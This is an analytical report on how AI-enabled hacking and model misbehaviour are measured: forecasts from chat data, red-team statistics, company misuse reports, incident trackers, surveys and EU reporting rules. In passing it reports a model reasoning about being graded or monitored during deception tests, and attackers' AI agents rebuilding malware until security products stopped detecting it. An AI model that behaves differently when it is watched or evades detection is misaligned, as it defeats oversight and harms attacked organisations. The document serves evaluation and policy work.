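A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it. Such thoughts appeared in 62–76% of runs on tests of deceptive or rule-breaking behaviour and in 0.12% of real conversations.

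### What outsiders can do with public data

Most of the evidence so far depends on private conversations that only OpenAI can see. To find out how well an outsider could do, the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 64% of the time.

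A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), tried the same approach on five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates. Withholding the model's private reasoning from the checker, which outsiders would not have, raised the average error for dishonesty and similar faults only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

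The method's errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about the use of tools, than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains little that would prompt such behaviour. This is a serious limitation for outsiders checking hacking risk, because the most worrying uses of a model for hacking involve agents.

### Rare harms and determined attackers

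The study forecasts how often a model misbehaves, but not how much harm results. It also relies on a checking model to detect misbehaviour. If the checking model misses the same kind of bad reply before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are wrong.

The choice of conversations matters more for security. The main study left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding product Codex, and the API, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model. It also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone building a hacking agent would probably use the API or Codex, and a careful criminal would opt out of sharing data, so the sample leaves out many of the people a security official most needs to know about.

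The method also has difficulty with new abilities, because the conversation openings it replays come from what people asked an older model to do. If that model couldn't break into a company network, few people will have spent long asking it to, so replaying their conversations won't show what happens once a model can. Williams and colleagues accept that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

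Any test that relies on sampling can miss rare events. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should reassure anyone. Suppose a harmful reply occurs either once in 1,000 prompts or, if the model is safer, once in 2,000. After *n* prompts with no harmful reply,

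odds of the higher rate = odds before × (0.999 ÷ 0.9995)ⁿ.

A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of one well-known public benchmark, multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. An official who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 44%, only slightly less than before. The same benchmark is more than large enough for a common harm, because 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds that the rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200. But once the higher rate falls below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts are too few to halve its odds.

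These calculations assume that the tester draws prompts more or less at random, but a determined attacker keeps changing the request until something works. An answer that comes up once in ten million ordinary conversations may therefore be easy to get on purpose. A red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, is a better guide. In Kaur's illustration, a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the red team fails, that single attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Random testing would need about 4,400 clean results to cut the odds as much if an unsafe model failed on 1 in 1,000 prompts and a safe one on 1 in 2,000. However, nobody knows what the 90% and 10% figures would be for a real red team. OpenAI describes its simulation as a complement to this kind of work, not a replacement.

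### Do hacking scores predict attacks?

A general search for research on predictive validity found no study relating models' scores on cyber tests to later misuse or attacks, though a more specialised search might.

The nearest category in OpenAI's study is "non-violent wrongdoing", which covers help with illegal acts that involve no direct violence and so presumably includes hacking. GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the challenging prompts in this category, and GPT-5.4 failed none. The researchers' formula predicted from this improvement that GPT-5.4 would give 0.7 bad replies per 100,000 in real use. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the actual figure was 11.4, not much lower than GPT-5.2's 13.2. A developer that looked only at the challenging prompts would have thought it had almost solved the problem. However, the study tested whether the model would help, and a test of how well it can hack might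 predict behaviour better or worse.

A study of hacking scores would also have to account for how the scores affect companies' decisions. Companies restrict the models that do best on these tests, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If little misuse of a restricted model follows, the score may have overstated the danger, or the restrictions may have worked. Scores have also risen steeply since 2023, so they will correlate with anything else that has grown over the same period, including the number of people who use AI. Misuse is hard to count as well, because companies can record only what they detect.

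Comparing kinds of attack instead of models would avoid some of these problems. Before a release, researchers could list the types of software flaw that the new model can exploit and its predecessors couldn't, along with similar types that it still can't exploit. They would register a forecast that attacks on the first group will grow faster, and check it a year later. General growth in crime or in AI use should affect both groups about equally, so faster growth in the first would be fairly good evidence that the test had helped predict attacks.

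## What AI companies' records show about misuse

Checking such a forecast would require a record of what attackers went on to do. AI companies' usage records are some of the earliest evidence, but the figures that companies publish are several steps removed from the requests and replies in their logs. Information is lost or distorted at every step as companies log activity, flag some of it as suspicious, investigate some of what they flag, try to work out who was responsible, and sort their findings into categories.

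### From a log to a statistic

Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a program that steals passwords, fix a bug in it, and sort the files the program sends back. The model's developer can log all of these requests, but it can't see what the program does on victims' computers unless the model is running the attack itself. The developer may know even less if the criminal reaches the model through another firm's product, because it learns how people use that product only if the other firm monitors them and passes the information on. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem.

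Software then searches the logs for signs of misuse. Attackers are rare, so even good software may flag mostly innocent users. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 of 10 million accounts belong to attackers, and that the software flags 80% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 800 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users. A higher threshold for flagging would spare more innocent users but miss more attackers, especially those who never state their purpose, as in Lukošiūtė and Swanda's neutral prompts.

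Investigators can't examine 10,800 accounts closely, so they presumably start with the ones that look most dangerous, and these end up with the most detailed records. A common but dull kind of misuse may lead to an automatic ban and no write-up.

Attribution means linking an account to a person or group. The number of accounts can differ from the number of attackers, because one criminal may run ten accounts, several may share one, and some use other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes attackers who stole AI access keys during their break-ins and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Intent is also uncertain, because honest security testers make many of the same requests as attackers.

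When an analyst finally classifies the case, the password stealer becomes one instance of "malware development", whether it infected one laptop or ten thousand.

### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures of this kind. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample is not random.

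They identified the attack techniques described in a summary of each account's activity and matched them to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which are broad goals such as gaining access or stealing data.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the threat the user seems to pose, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Risk equations usually multiply these parts instead. If someone uses Claude to write working malware but investigators know of no victim, multiplying would give a score of zero, while adding keeps the score high enough to get the case noticed. However, the score doesn't estimate expected loss, and Guru and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

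Most of the users were preparing attacks. Malware development was the most common activity, involving 560 accounts (67.3%), and 64.7% of accounts used Claude to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered.

More than 6.5% of these attackers may have reached lateral movement, because the logs show only what Claude did. If Claude wrote a program that later spread through a network on its own, the account would count under malware and not under lateral movement. The sample also leaves out accounts with thin records, so neither percentage is a good estimate for everyone who misuses Claude.

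### Did attackers become more dangerous?

In the study, the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Better detection of riskier accounts could explain much of a rise in their share of documented misuse. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 500 riskier accounts misuse Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches and documents 20% of each group, or 200 low-risk accounts and 100 riskier ones, so the riskier share is 33%. In the second half, it still documents 20% of the low-risk accounts but 50% of the riskier ones, or 200 and 250. The riskier share rises to 56%, although the attackers haven't changed.

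This would account for the whole rise only if Anthropic's success with riskier accounts had improved about two and a half times as much as its success with the others. That would be a big improvement in a year, so some of the rise is probably real.

The changes in what users asked for were smaller. Use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and to automate data theft by 6.2%, while its use to develop attack tools fell by 12% and for phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI at later stages of an attack. The pattern fits that explanation but would also appear if Anthropic had become better at spotting people already inside a network.

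Modest changes in behaviour can produce a large jump in the share of risky accounts. Between a third and just over half of the accounts were at or above the cut-off for medium risk, so the cut-off must be near the middle of the accounts' scores, and a small general increase in scores would push many accounts over it. Lateral movement can't explain most of the jump. Only 54 accounts used Claude for it in the whole year, but the second half of the year had roughly 94 more accounts at medium risk or above than the first, assuming the two halves contained about the same number of accounts.

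Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but a rising share of risky accounts in a selected sample is not evidence for it.

### The campaign that looked ordinary

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a state-sponsored spying campaign that had broken into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. The attackers ran Claude Code on a computer set up for hacking and connected it to open-source tools that security testers use. Claude then did much of a human operator's work, scouting networks, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and collecting data. It chose many of its next steps based on what it found. People stepped in only at a few key moments, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same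 study.

The campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, but the number of techniques it used was not unusual. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, similar to dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across the whole sample, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores.

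Two attackers might both scout a network, exploit a flaw, steal a password and copy files. One asks a chatbot for advice and types every command himself, and gets through one company a week. The other has built a scaffold that lets an AI agent do all four jobs at 20 companies at once. Both use the same four techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, but the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that links the steps together and decides what to do next, so the data don't show the main difference between the attackers. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how the catalogue could cover this.

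The number of techniques an attacker uses may also have become a poorer guide to skill. The least skilled users in the sample averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic attributes this small gap to AI now doing the technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. This is plausible, but the study has no comparison group of attackers without AI, and someone whose activity is better documented will appear to use more techniques.

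The perfect score is weaker evidence for the scoring method than it seems. Anthropic published the method seven months after disclosing the campaign, and two of the score's three parts are the user's threat profile and the impact. A state-sponsored group with known victims was bound to score high on both. To show that the score can identify such a group early, Anthropic would need to calculate it from what investigators knew in the first few days.

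A similar problem affects lateral movement, which Guru and colleagues call the strongest marker of a high-risk user. Accounts that used it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. But the researchers also list it among the activities weighted most heavily in the score, so part of the gap comes from the scoring itself.

### What the other companies count

OpenAI's threat reports consist mainly of case studies. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described criminals who used AI to do their existing work faster and with fewer errors, and noted that more of them seemed to be using several companies' models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) made the same point about a Chinese influence operation. The most recent report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), covers one Russian and one Iranian propaganda operation,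 so it adds little about hacking.

Google has a wider view of misuse. Its Threat Intelligence Group publishes several editions of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* a year. The May edition drew on activity on Google's Gemini models, the group's own research, and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that companies call in after a break-in. The November edition (2026) also covers the misuse of other companies' AI tools, and describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of agents that work on their own.

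Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026 and mostly counts attacks whether or not they involved AI, such as malicious files blocked and fraudulent emails detected. An earlier edition counted AI-generated material used in influence campaigns. Microsoft found more than 200 instances from state adversaries in July 2025, over ten times as many as in July 2023, according to California Insider's *Microsoft: Sharp Increase in AI-Aided Cyberattacks From Russia, China*. Some of that increase may be due to Microsoft getting better at recognising AI-generated content.

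None of these headline findings is a rate of AI misuse, because none includes the total from which its cases come. The table lists what each company would have to add to give a rate.

| Company | What it reports | What a rate would need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 832 selected accounts, and separate case studies | All banned accounts and all active accounts |
| OpenAI | Case studies of operations it disrupted | All the operations it detected and all active accounts |
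| Google | Trends from Gemini, Mandiant and research | Separate totals for Gemini users and Mandiant's cases |
| Microsoft | Attacks of all kinds against its customers | The number of those attacks that used AI |

Microsoft reports some proportions, including the share of intrusions that involved data theft, but for that figure it counts intrusions in general, whether or not they involved AI.

Using a user count from another source doesn't help much in estimating a misuse rate. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites a figure of 18.9 million monthly users for Claude in early 2026, or about 23,000 for each of the 832 banned accounts. That ratio isn't a misuse rate, because it compares a selected part of a year's bans with the users in a single month.

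The companies agree on the direction of change. Anthropic wrote in September that AI carried out or coordinated the work in most of the operations it described, and that criminals and lone individuals had taken up the methods of the November 2025 campaign. Google's agreement is useful evidence because its Mandiant investigators start from victims' networks rather than an AI company's logs. However, both companies choose striking cases to write about, and Anthropic acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse".

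Officials may soon learn very little from counting the attackers who use AI. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, thinks "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", as quoted in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If he is right, it would be more useful to measure how much of an attack the AI carries out. The same article describes a campaign in which AI agents broke into a cloud system and then planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials, all in under six hours.

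### What a test could not have shown

Even a perfect test of Claude's hacking ability would not have shown who would use that ability or against whom. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian spying operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attackers were particularly interested in military drones. To reach some of their targets, they broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to their own servers, a method that a test designer would probably not have thought of.

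The same operation provides evidence about attacks against active defenders, which most cyber ranges lack. The attackers had AI agents check whether security products were detecting their malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the program until it was no longer detected. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden onto defenders, since a new detection rule used to slow an attacker down. It qualifies this with "at least in theory", which is appropriate because the case involves one capable group and doesn't establish how often attackers can evade detection this way.

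Usage records can also give some idea of the consequences of misuse. In another case, suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected sets of access tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A test might show that a model can steal a token, but the damage in this case depended on how many organisations had trusted the same supplier.

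These records can't establish uplift. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and Anthropic notes that criminals were searching the internet for weak systems long before AI. Anthropic's experienced investigators judged that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but they had no comparable group working without AI to measure against.

Finding no misuse is even harder to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and it credits the models' safeguards. This is encouraging, but the public had access to Fable for less than three months of that period. Attackers may also have preferred models with fewer restrictions, or Anthropic may have failed to detect some malicious hacking.

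### What companies miss or keep to themselves

Usage records leave out undetected attackers and anyone who runs an open-weight model privately, and bans may push more people towards those models. A fall in the number of suspicious accounts could therefore mean that attackers have given up or that they have moved somewhere the company can't see.

An attacker who uses several models creates a subtler problem. Suppose the attacker writes phishing emails with one company's model, builds malware with another's and sorts the stolen data with an open-weight model. The first two companies each see a small and fairly ordinary part of the operation, and no company sees all of it. Each of the two might reasonably give the attacker a low risk score.

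Companies also decide what to publish. A report on a foiled attack makes the company look vigilant, and Google and Microsoft sell security services to people who worry about such attacks. A report on an attack that the company failed to notice for months would be embarrassing and might lead to lawsuits. Published reports therefore probably overrepresent successes, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it disrupted the activity in every case it describes.

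Rao and colleagues heard similar concerns when they gathered views on monitoring for the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their report, NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants. Some participants complained that companies had little incentive to report incidents, and that it was unclear where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Others said many organisations don't check whether users are breaking their terms of service.

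Participants also warned of the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get. A policymaker who relies on company logs, for example, will learn most about attackers who use well-monitored American services. The report is a useful list of gaps but doesn't measure their size. Its literature review also stopped in June 2025, before the spying campaign came to light.

### Letting outsiders check

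Outsiders could correct some of these biases if they could examine companies' logs, but the logs contain private conversations and business secrets. Rao and colleagues note that companies may have no legal right to share personal data without consent, and that promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Removing names doesn't always protect people's identities, because the times and details of their activity may still identify them.

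One partial solution is to publish patterns instead of conversations. Anthropic's Clio tool groups conversations by topic and gives analysts a summary of each group. Its developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and acknowledge that they can't be certain what a user intended. The trade-off is especially difficult for hacking because the most important cases are rare. If a tool hid every group with fewer than 100 accounts, it would hide the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement.

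Another option is to let selected outsiders see more. Vadlamani and colleagues describe who usually gets what access to a deployed AI system. A company's own staff can inspect everything. Trusted auditors and regulators get partial access, and regulators sometimes get more. Independent researchers and ordinary users can only send the model requests and read its answers. They can test whether the model would help an attacker but can't see whether any attacker has asked, so they can't check a company's figures on misuse.

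A company could let an auditor run agreed searches on the company's machines and release only the totals, such as how many accounts were active each month and how many the company had flagged, reviewed and banned. The auditor would not need to take any conversations away. The auditor could also review a random sample of the flagged accounts, including those that investigators had not pursued, to find out how unusual the published cases were.

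The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% would be a good place to start. Anthropic could run its latest detection software on the logs from both halves of the year, and an auditor could then score a random sample of the flagged accounts from each half. This would keep improvements in detection from distorting the comparison. Anthropic would have to do this before deleting the older logs, so its privacy commitments also limit how far back anyone can check.

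## What incident records can and cannot show

Incident records start with attacks that somebody noticed, rather than with what attackers typed into a company's model, so they can include attacks through open-weight models, which company logs miss. But an attack enters a database only after several steps, and some kinds of attack are more likely than others to be lost at each step.

### From a break-in to a database entry

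Somebody has to discover an attack before it can be recorded. Victims of ransomware find out quickly because the attackers demand money, but an organisation may never notice a spy who copies its files and leaves. Records therefore overrepresent easily noticed attacks and victims with good monitoring.

Investigators then have to decide whether AI played a part. Sometimes they recover the attacker's prompts or find malware that contacts a language model, but often they rely on style. In May 2026 Google attributed an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw to AI partly because the code contained tutorial-like explanatory notes, according to the OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026). Cisco's threat research group, Talos, also infers attackers' use of AI from the material they leave behind. This method works best on careless attackers, since one who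 deletes the notes looks like someone who never used a model. It may also lead investigators to conclude that an attacker used a model when the attacker only copied machine-written code from the internet.

Commercial interests also bias which incidents are disclosed. Victims often prefer to keep quiet, while security firms have a reason to publicise attacks that involve AI. Database maintainers then have to find the reports and decide how much to trust them. Reports are easier to find if they are in English and got a lot of press coverage.

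The spying campaign that used Claude Code went through all of these steps. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it two months later. The attackers tried to get into roughly 30 organisations and may have succeeded at four, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. The database lists the campaign as one incident, though another compiler could reasonably have counted four or 30.

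The incident record for the reported cyberattack using Anthropic's AI lists 34 press reports, including UPI's *Chinese hackers hijack Anthropic AI in 1st 'large scale' cyberattack* (2025). Their central claims come from Anthropic, which had the logs, so the number of reports does little to confirm those claims. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), also listed, reported that outside researchers were much more cautious about the campaign's significance.

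The steps multiply:

entries = attacks × share discovered × share linked to AI × share published × share collected.

Suppose there are 1,000 AI-assisted attacks in a year. Victims discover half, investigators link 20% of those to AI, somebody publishes 40% of the linked cases, and a database records half of the published ones. That makes 20 entries. If each share is a quarter higher the next year, another 1,000 attacks produce 49 entries, so the count more than doubles even though the number of attacks hasn't changed.

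### A tracker of AI-assisted attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a tracker by the security writer Daniel Miessler, lists attacks since 2023 where a published report states that attackers used AI or there is credible reason to suspect they did. It listed 289 cases on 17 November 2026.

| Year | Cases | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
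| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Each case has one of three grades. The 146 "confirmed" cases each have a statement from the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator, backed by evidence such as recovered prompts or the provider's logs. In the 110 "strong" cases, a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as machine-written code. The other 33 cases are "suspected" because their evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's boast.

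The grades rate the evidence that AI was used, so a high grade doesn't mean that AI made much difference or that the attack worked. One confirmed case, for example, is an attempt in 2024 to deceive staff at the password-manager company LastPass with a fake recording of its chief executive's voice. A "confirmed" grade also doesn't mean that anyone has checked the claim independently. Only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed cases don't.

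The label "AI did attack work" also needs careful reading. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026), the newsletter that introduced the tracker, presents the equivalent figures as cases of AI "running the attack". But the category combines 25 cases in which the AI ran on its own with 67 in which it was semi-autonomous. In the other 197, it assisted a person.

The tracker is on course for about 200 cases in 2026, two and a half times the 2025 total. As the invented example shows, fairly modest improvements in detection and reporting could produce growth on that scale. The tracker may also exaggerate the rise because Miessler built it over a few weeks this autumn, reconstructing earlier years from the reports he could still find. Investigators in 2023 also had less reason to look for AI.

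The kinds of attack have changed too. All five cases from 2023 involve faked faces or voices, including a staged kidnapping call. Five of the 27 cases from 2024 are dated February 2024 and involve state-backed groups that used ChatGPT. OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed those five together, so almost a fifth of the year's cases came from a single announcement.

The growing share of cases in which AI did attack work is better evidence of a real change, because that share would stay the same if security firms published more reports of every kind. Selective reporting could explain the whole rise from 16% to 45% only if the chance of an AI-run attack being reported, relative to that of an AI-assisted attack, had roughly quadrupled in a year. Some of the rise is probably spurious, since publishers find AI-run attacks more exciting and investigators now look for them, but these reasons alone seem too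 weak to explain a fourfold change.

Miessler warns on the site that it counts published reports, and he expects to have missed some cases and got others wrong. Individual entries can still be valuable, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of attack has happened outside a test, but the annual totals are much less informative.

### Two broader databases

The AI Incident Database covers every sort of harm from AI, so its totals are a poor measure of AI-enabled hacking. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *AI Incident and Benchmark Trends* (2026) by the security consultancy RockCyber. That 55% rise could have come entirely from deepfakes. RockCyber's breakdown of the 37 incidents added in June 2024 has no category for hacking. The largest group was disinformation and deepfakes, with nine cases, and there were five frauds and scams.

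The database added fewer cases in 2022, which RockCyber attributes to a limit on collection rather than a real decline in incidents. The database relies on the news media and underrepresents harms outside the English-speaking world, which its editors acknowledge and are trying to correct.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor that groups news articles and uses software to write the summaries and explain each classification. It records both incidents, in which harm occurred, and "hazards", which are events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm.

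The entry *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026* in the OECD's monitor is based on predictions by the credit-reporting company Experian. Four news sites ran almost identical articles about them on 2 December 2025. According to the entry's summary, Experian reported no specific incident caused by AI. "Hazard" is the right label under the monitor's rules, but anyone who adds up all the monitor's entries on AI and hacking will count a company's predictions alongside real thefts.

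Other entries are harder to interpret. According to the summary of the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), the AI-driven attacks enabled data theft. But according to the explanation below it, the autonomous attacks failed at the login stage, and the same person then stole data by conventional methods. A researcher who read only the summary would record a successful AI attack, although the case is closer to evidence of what the AI couldn't do.

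The OECD's *AI Models Enable Unprecedented Cyberattacks, Raising Global Security Concerns* (2026) combines several attacks and some expert warnings in one entry. Its summary lists Mythos among the models that attackers had used, but Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Mythos. Either Anthropic missed something or, more likely, the software confused warnings about Mythos with attacks that used other models.

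The three collections differ in what they count:

| Collection | One entry covers | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Hacking Incidents | One operation | Attackers' use of AI, stated or credibly suspected |
| AI Incident Database | One incident and all the press reports about it | Harm or near harm from AI in use, under flexible rules |
| OECD monitor | A group of news articles | Harm from AI, or a plausible risk of it |

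Incident databases overlap, so adding their totals would count some attacks two or three times. The Claude Code campaign, for instance, is in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, where the entry is titled *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025).

### Asking the victims

Surveys ask organisations directly, so they do not depend on news coverage. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* covered 602 organisations that had a data security incident between March 2025 and February 2026. AI-driven attacks made up a quarter of the malicious incidents, an increase of 56%, according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy. If the 56% refers to the share, the share rose from about 16% to 25%.

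IBM's figure depends on what the victims could recognise. Deepfake impersonation was the largest group of reported AI-driven attacks, followed by AI-enabled malware and AI-generated phishing. An employee who gets a video call from a fake finance director may well realise afterwards that AI was involved. If an attacker uses a model to find a flaw in the company's server, the victim sees only the break-in. So the survey probably overstates the share of AI-driven attacks that use deepfakes, and it could miss much of the technical hacking that capability tests measure.

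A quarter is low compared with the result of a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security company Semperis. Criminals had used AI in the ransomware attacks on 84% of the surveyed victims, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. But only 0.4% of the phishing complaints that the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI. The three figures concern different crimes and people, so they don't strictly contradict one another, but their wide range suggests that the answer depends heavily on who is asked and what they count as AI involvement. If criminals now use AI for routine work, as Google's chief threat analyst assumes, even 84% could be too low, and it would be little evidence of how much damage the AI added.

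Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* is one of the most widely used sources on how breaches happen. Guru and colleagues mention that its 2026 edition includes some of the results from Anthropic's study of banned accounts. Those results describe what the users of those accounts asked Claude to do, so they can't establish what share of the breaches in Verizon's own data involved AI. A policymaker who cites Anthropic and Verizon as separate sources for these results would be counting the same evidence twice.

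None of these surveys can show whether breaches are becoming more common. IBM's sample includes only organisations that had an incident, so it would look much the same if the number of breaches across the economy doubled or halved.

### The missing denominator

A rate is a count divided by the number of organisations or people who could have been counted. Calculating AI's share of attacks also takes a count of all attacks, and the counts that exist rarely follow the same rules as the counts of AI cases. The consultancy Thomas Murray recorded 567 attacks on the United States in July 2026, 19.8% of its world total, which implies about 2,860 worldwide. Miessler's tracker has averaged about 17 cases a month this year. Dividing 17 by 2,860 gives 0.6%, but this isn't AI's share of attacks, because most of Thomas Murray's cases would never have been investigated closely enough to link them to AI.

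Polls of the public can estimate how common cyber incidents are because they also count people who haven't experienced one. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out, and again in September. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one. This is evidence against a sudden wave of attacks on ordinary people over the summer, but it doesn't rule out a modest rise. For example, if each poll had 1,000 respondents and 10% reported an incident in June, an increase to 12% would be within the margin of error. A poll of individuals would also miss most attacks on companies.

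### The October surge

Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, and most reported large increases in breaches, many between 30% and 100%. According to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), Cisco's incidents were more than double their average for the year, and Kroll's were up 72% on October 2025. But Sophos and Huntress saw no change from a year earlier. Rapid7's total rose 41%, while its number of severe incidents stayed level.

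The finding became simpler as it spread. Kobie (2026) opens an article on the same survey, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, by reporting that breaches had doubled, which was the top of the usual range.

The firms also measured different things, with some counting incidents and others counting requests for help. Sygnia, an Israeli firm, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had in the first half of the year. Those victims presumably called other firms, so one breach may appear in several firms' figures for requests. Counts of completed investigations can instead understate the number of breaches, because they can't exceed what the staff can handle.

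Data from the insurance broker Marsh agree with most of the survey. Its clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Client growth is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Marsh would have had to roughly double its number of clients in five months. But one breach at a shared supplier could account for many of the reports, and a comparison with October 2025 would have been better. The link to AI is a judgement by Meredith Schnur, a Marsh executive, who said the company "could attribute AI to a significant number". The article doesn't give that number or the evidence for her judgement.

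Together, these figures make it likely that attacks on companies really rose in October, but they are much weaker evidence that any particular model caused the rise.

Part of the difficulty is how often AI companies released new models. Fable 5 appeared in June, GPT-5.6 launched broadly in July, and Fable 5.1 followed in September. An increase in recorded incidents during almost any month of the second half of 2026 would have come soon after a release.

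Software developers and security researchers also used new models to find old flaws, and in July notable organisations published around 2,500 serious ones, about five times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI. On 21 October European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Once a flaw is public, an attacker can exploit it on unpatched machines with or without AI. Some of the October attacks may therefore have used flaws that defenders found with AI, and keeping the best models away from criminals would not have prevented those attacks.

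Better detection can also produce a temporary surge in recorded breaches. IBM found that organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security identified and contained breaches about 65 days faster than those that didn't. If a group of companies with a steady 100 breaches a month adopted tools that discovered each one 65 days sooner, it would discover about 217 more breaches than usual during the changeover, because it would be catching up on old ones. The count would then return to 100 a month.

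A comparison group would help to separate these explanations. Suppose attacks through a type of flaw that a new model can exploit rise from 100 to 200 a month, while attacks with stolen passwords, which the model doesn't help with, rise from 100 to 160. General growth in crime and reporting would explain a rise to 160 in both groups. The model might explain why the first group rose to 200, which is 25% higher. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, since defenders may have published flaws of that type at the same time. It would still be far better than comparing October with May, but none of the October figures allow this comparison.

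### What the law requires companies to report

A legal duty to report an incident applies whether or not journalists cover it. Current laws place separate reporting duties on the companies that develop AI models and on the organisations that suffer attacks.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", to track serious incidents. They must report these without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. RockCyber points out that the OECD's definition is wider because it does not require harm to be serious or irreversible.

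The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model contributed to the incident.

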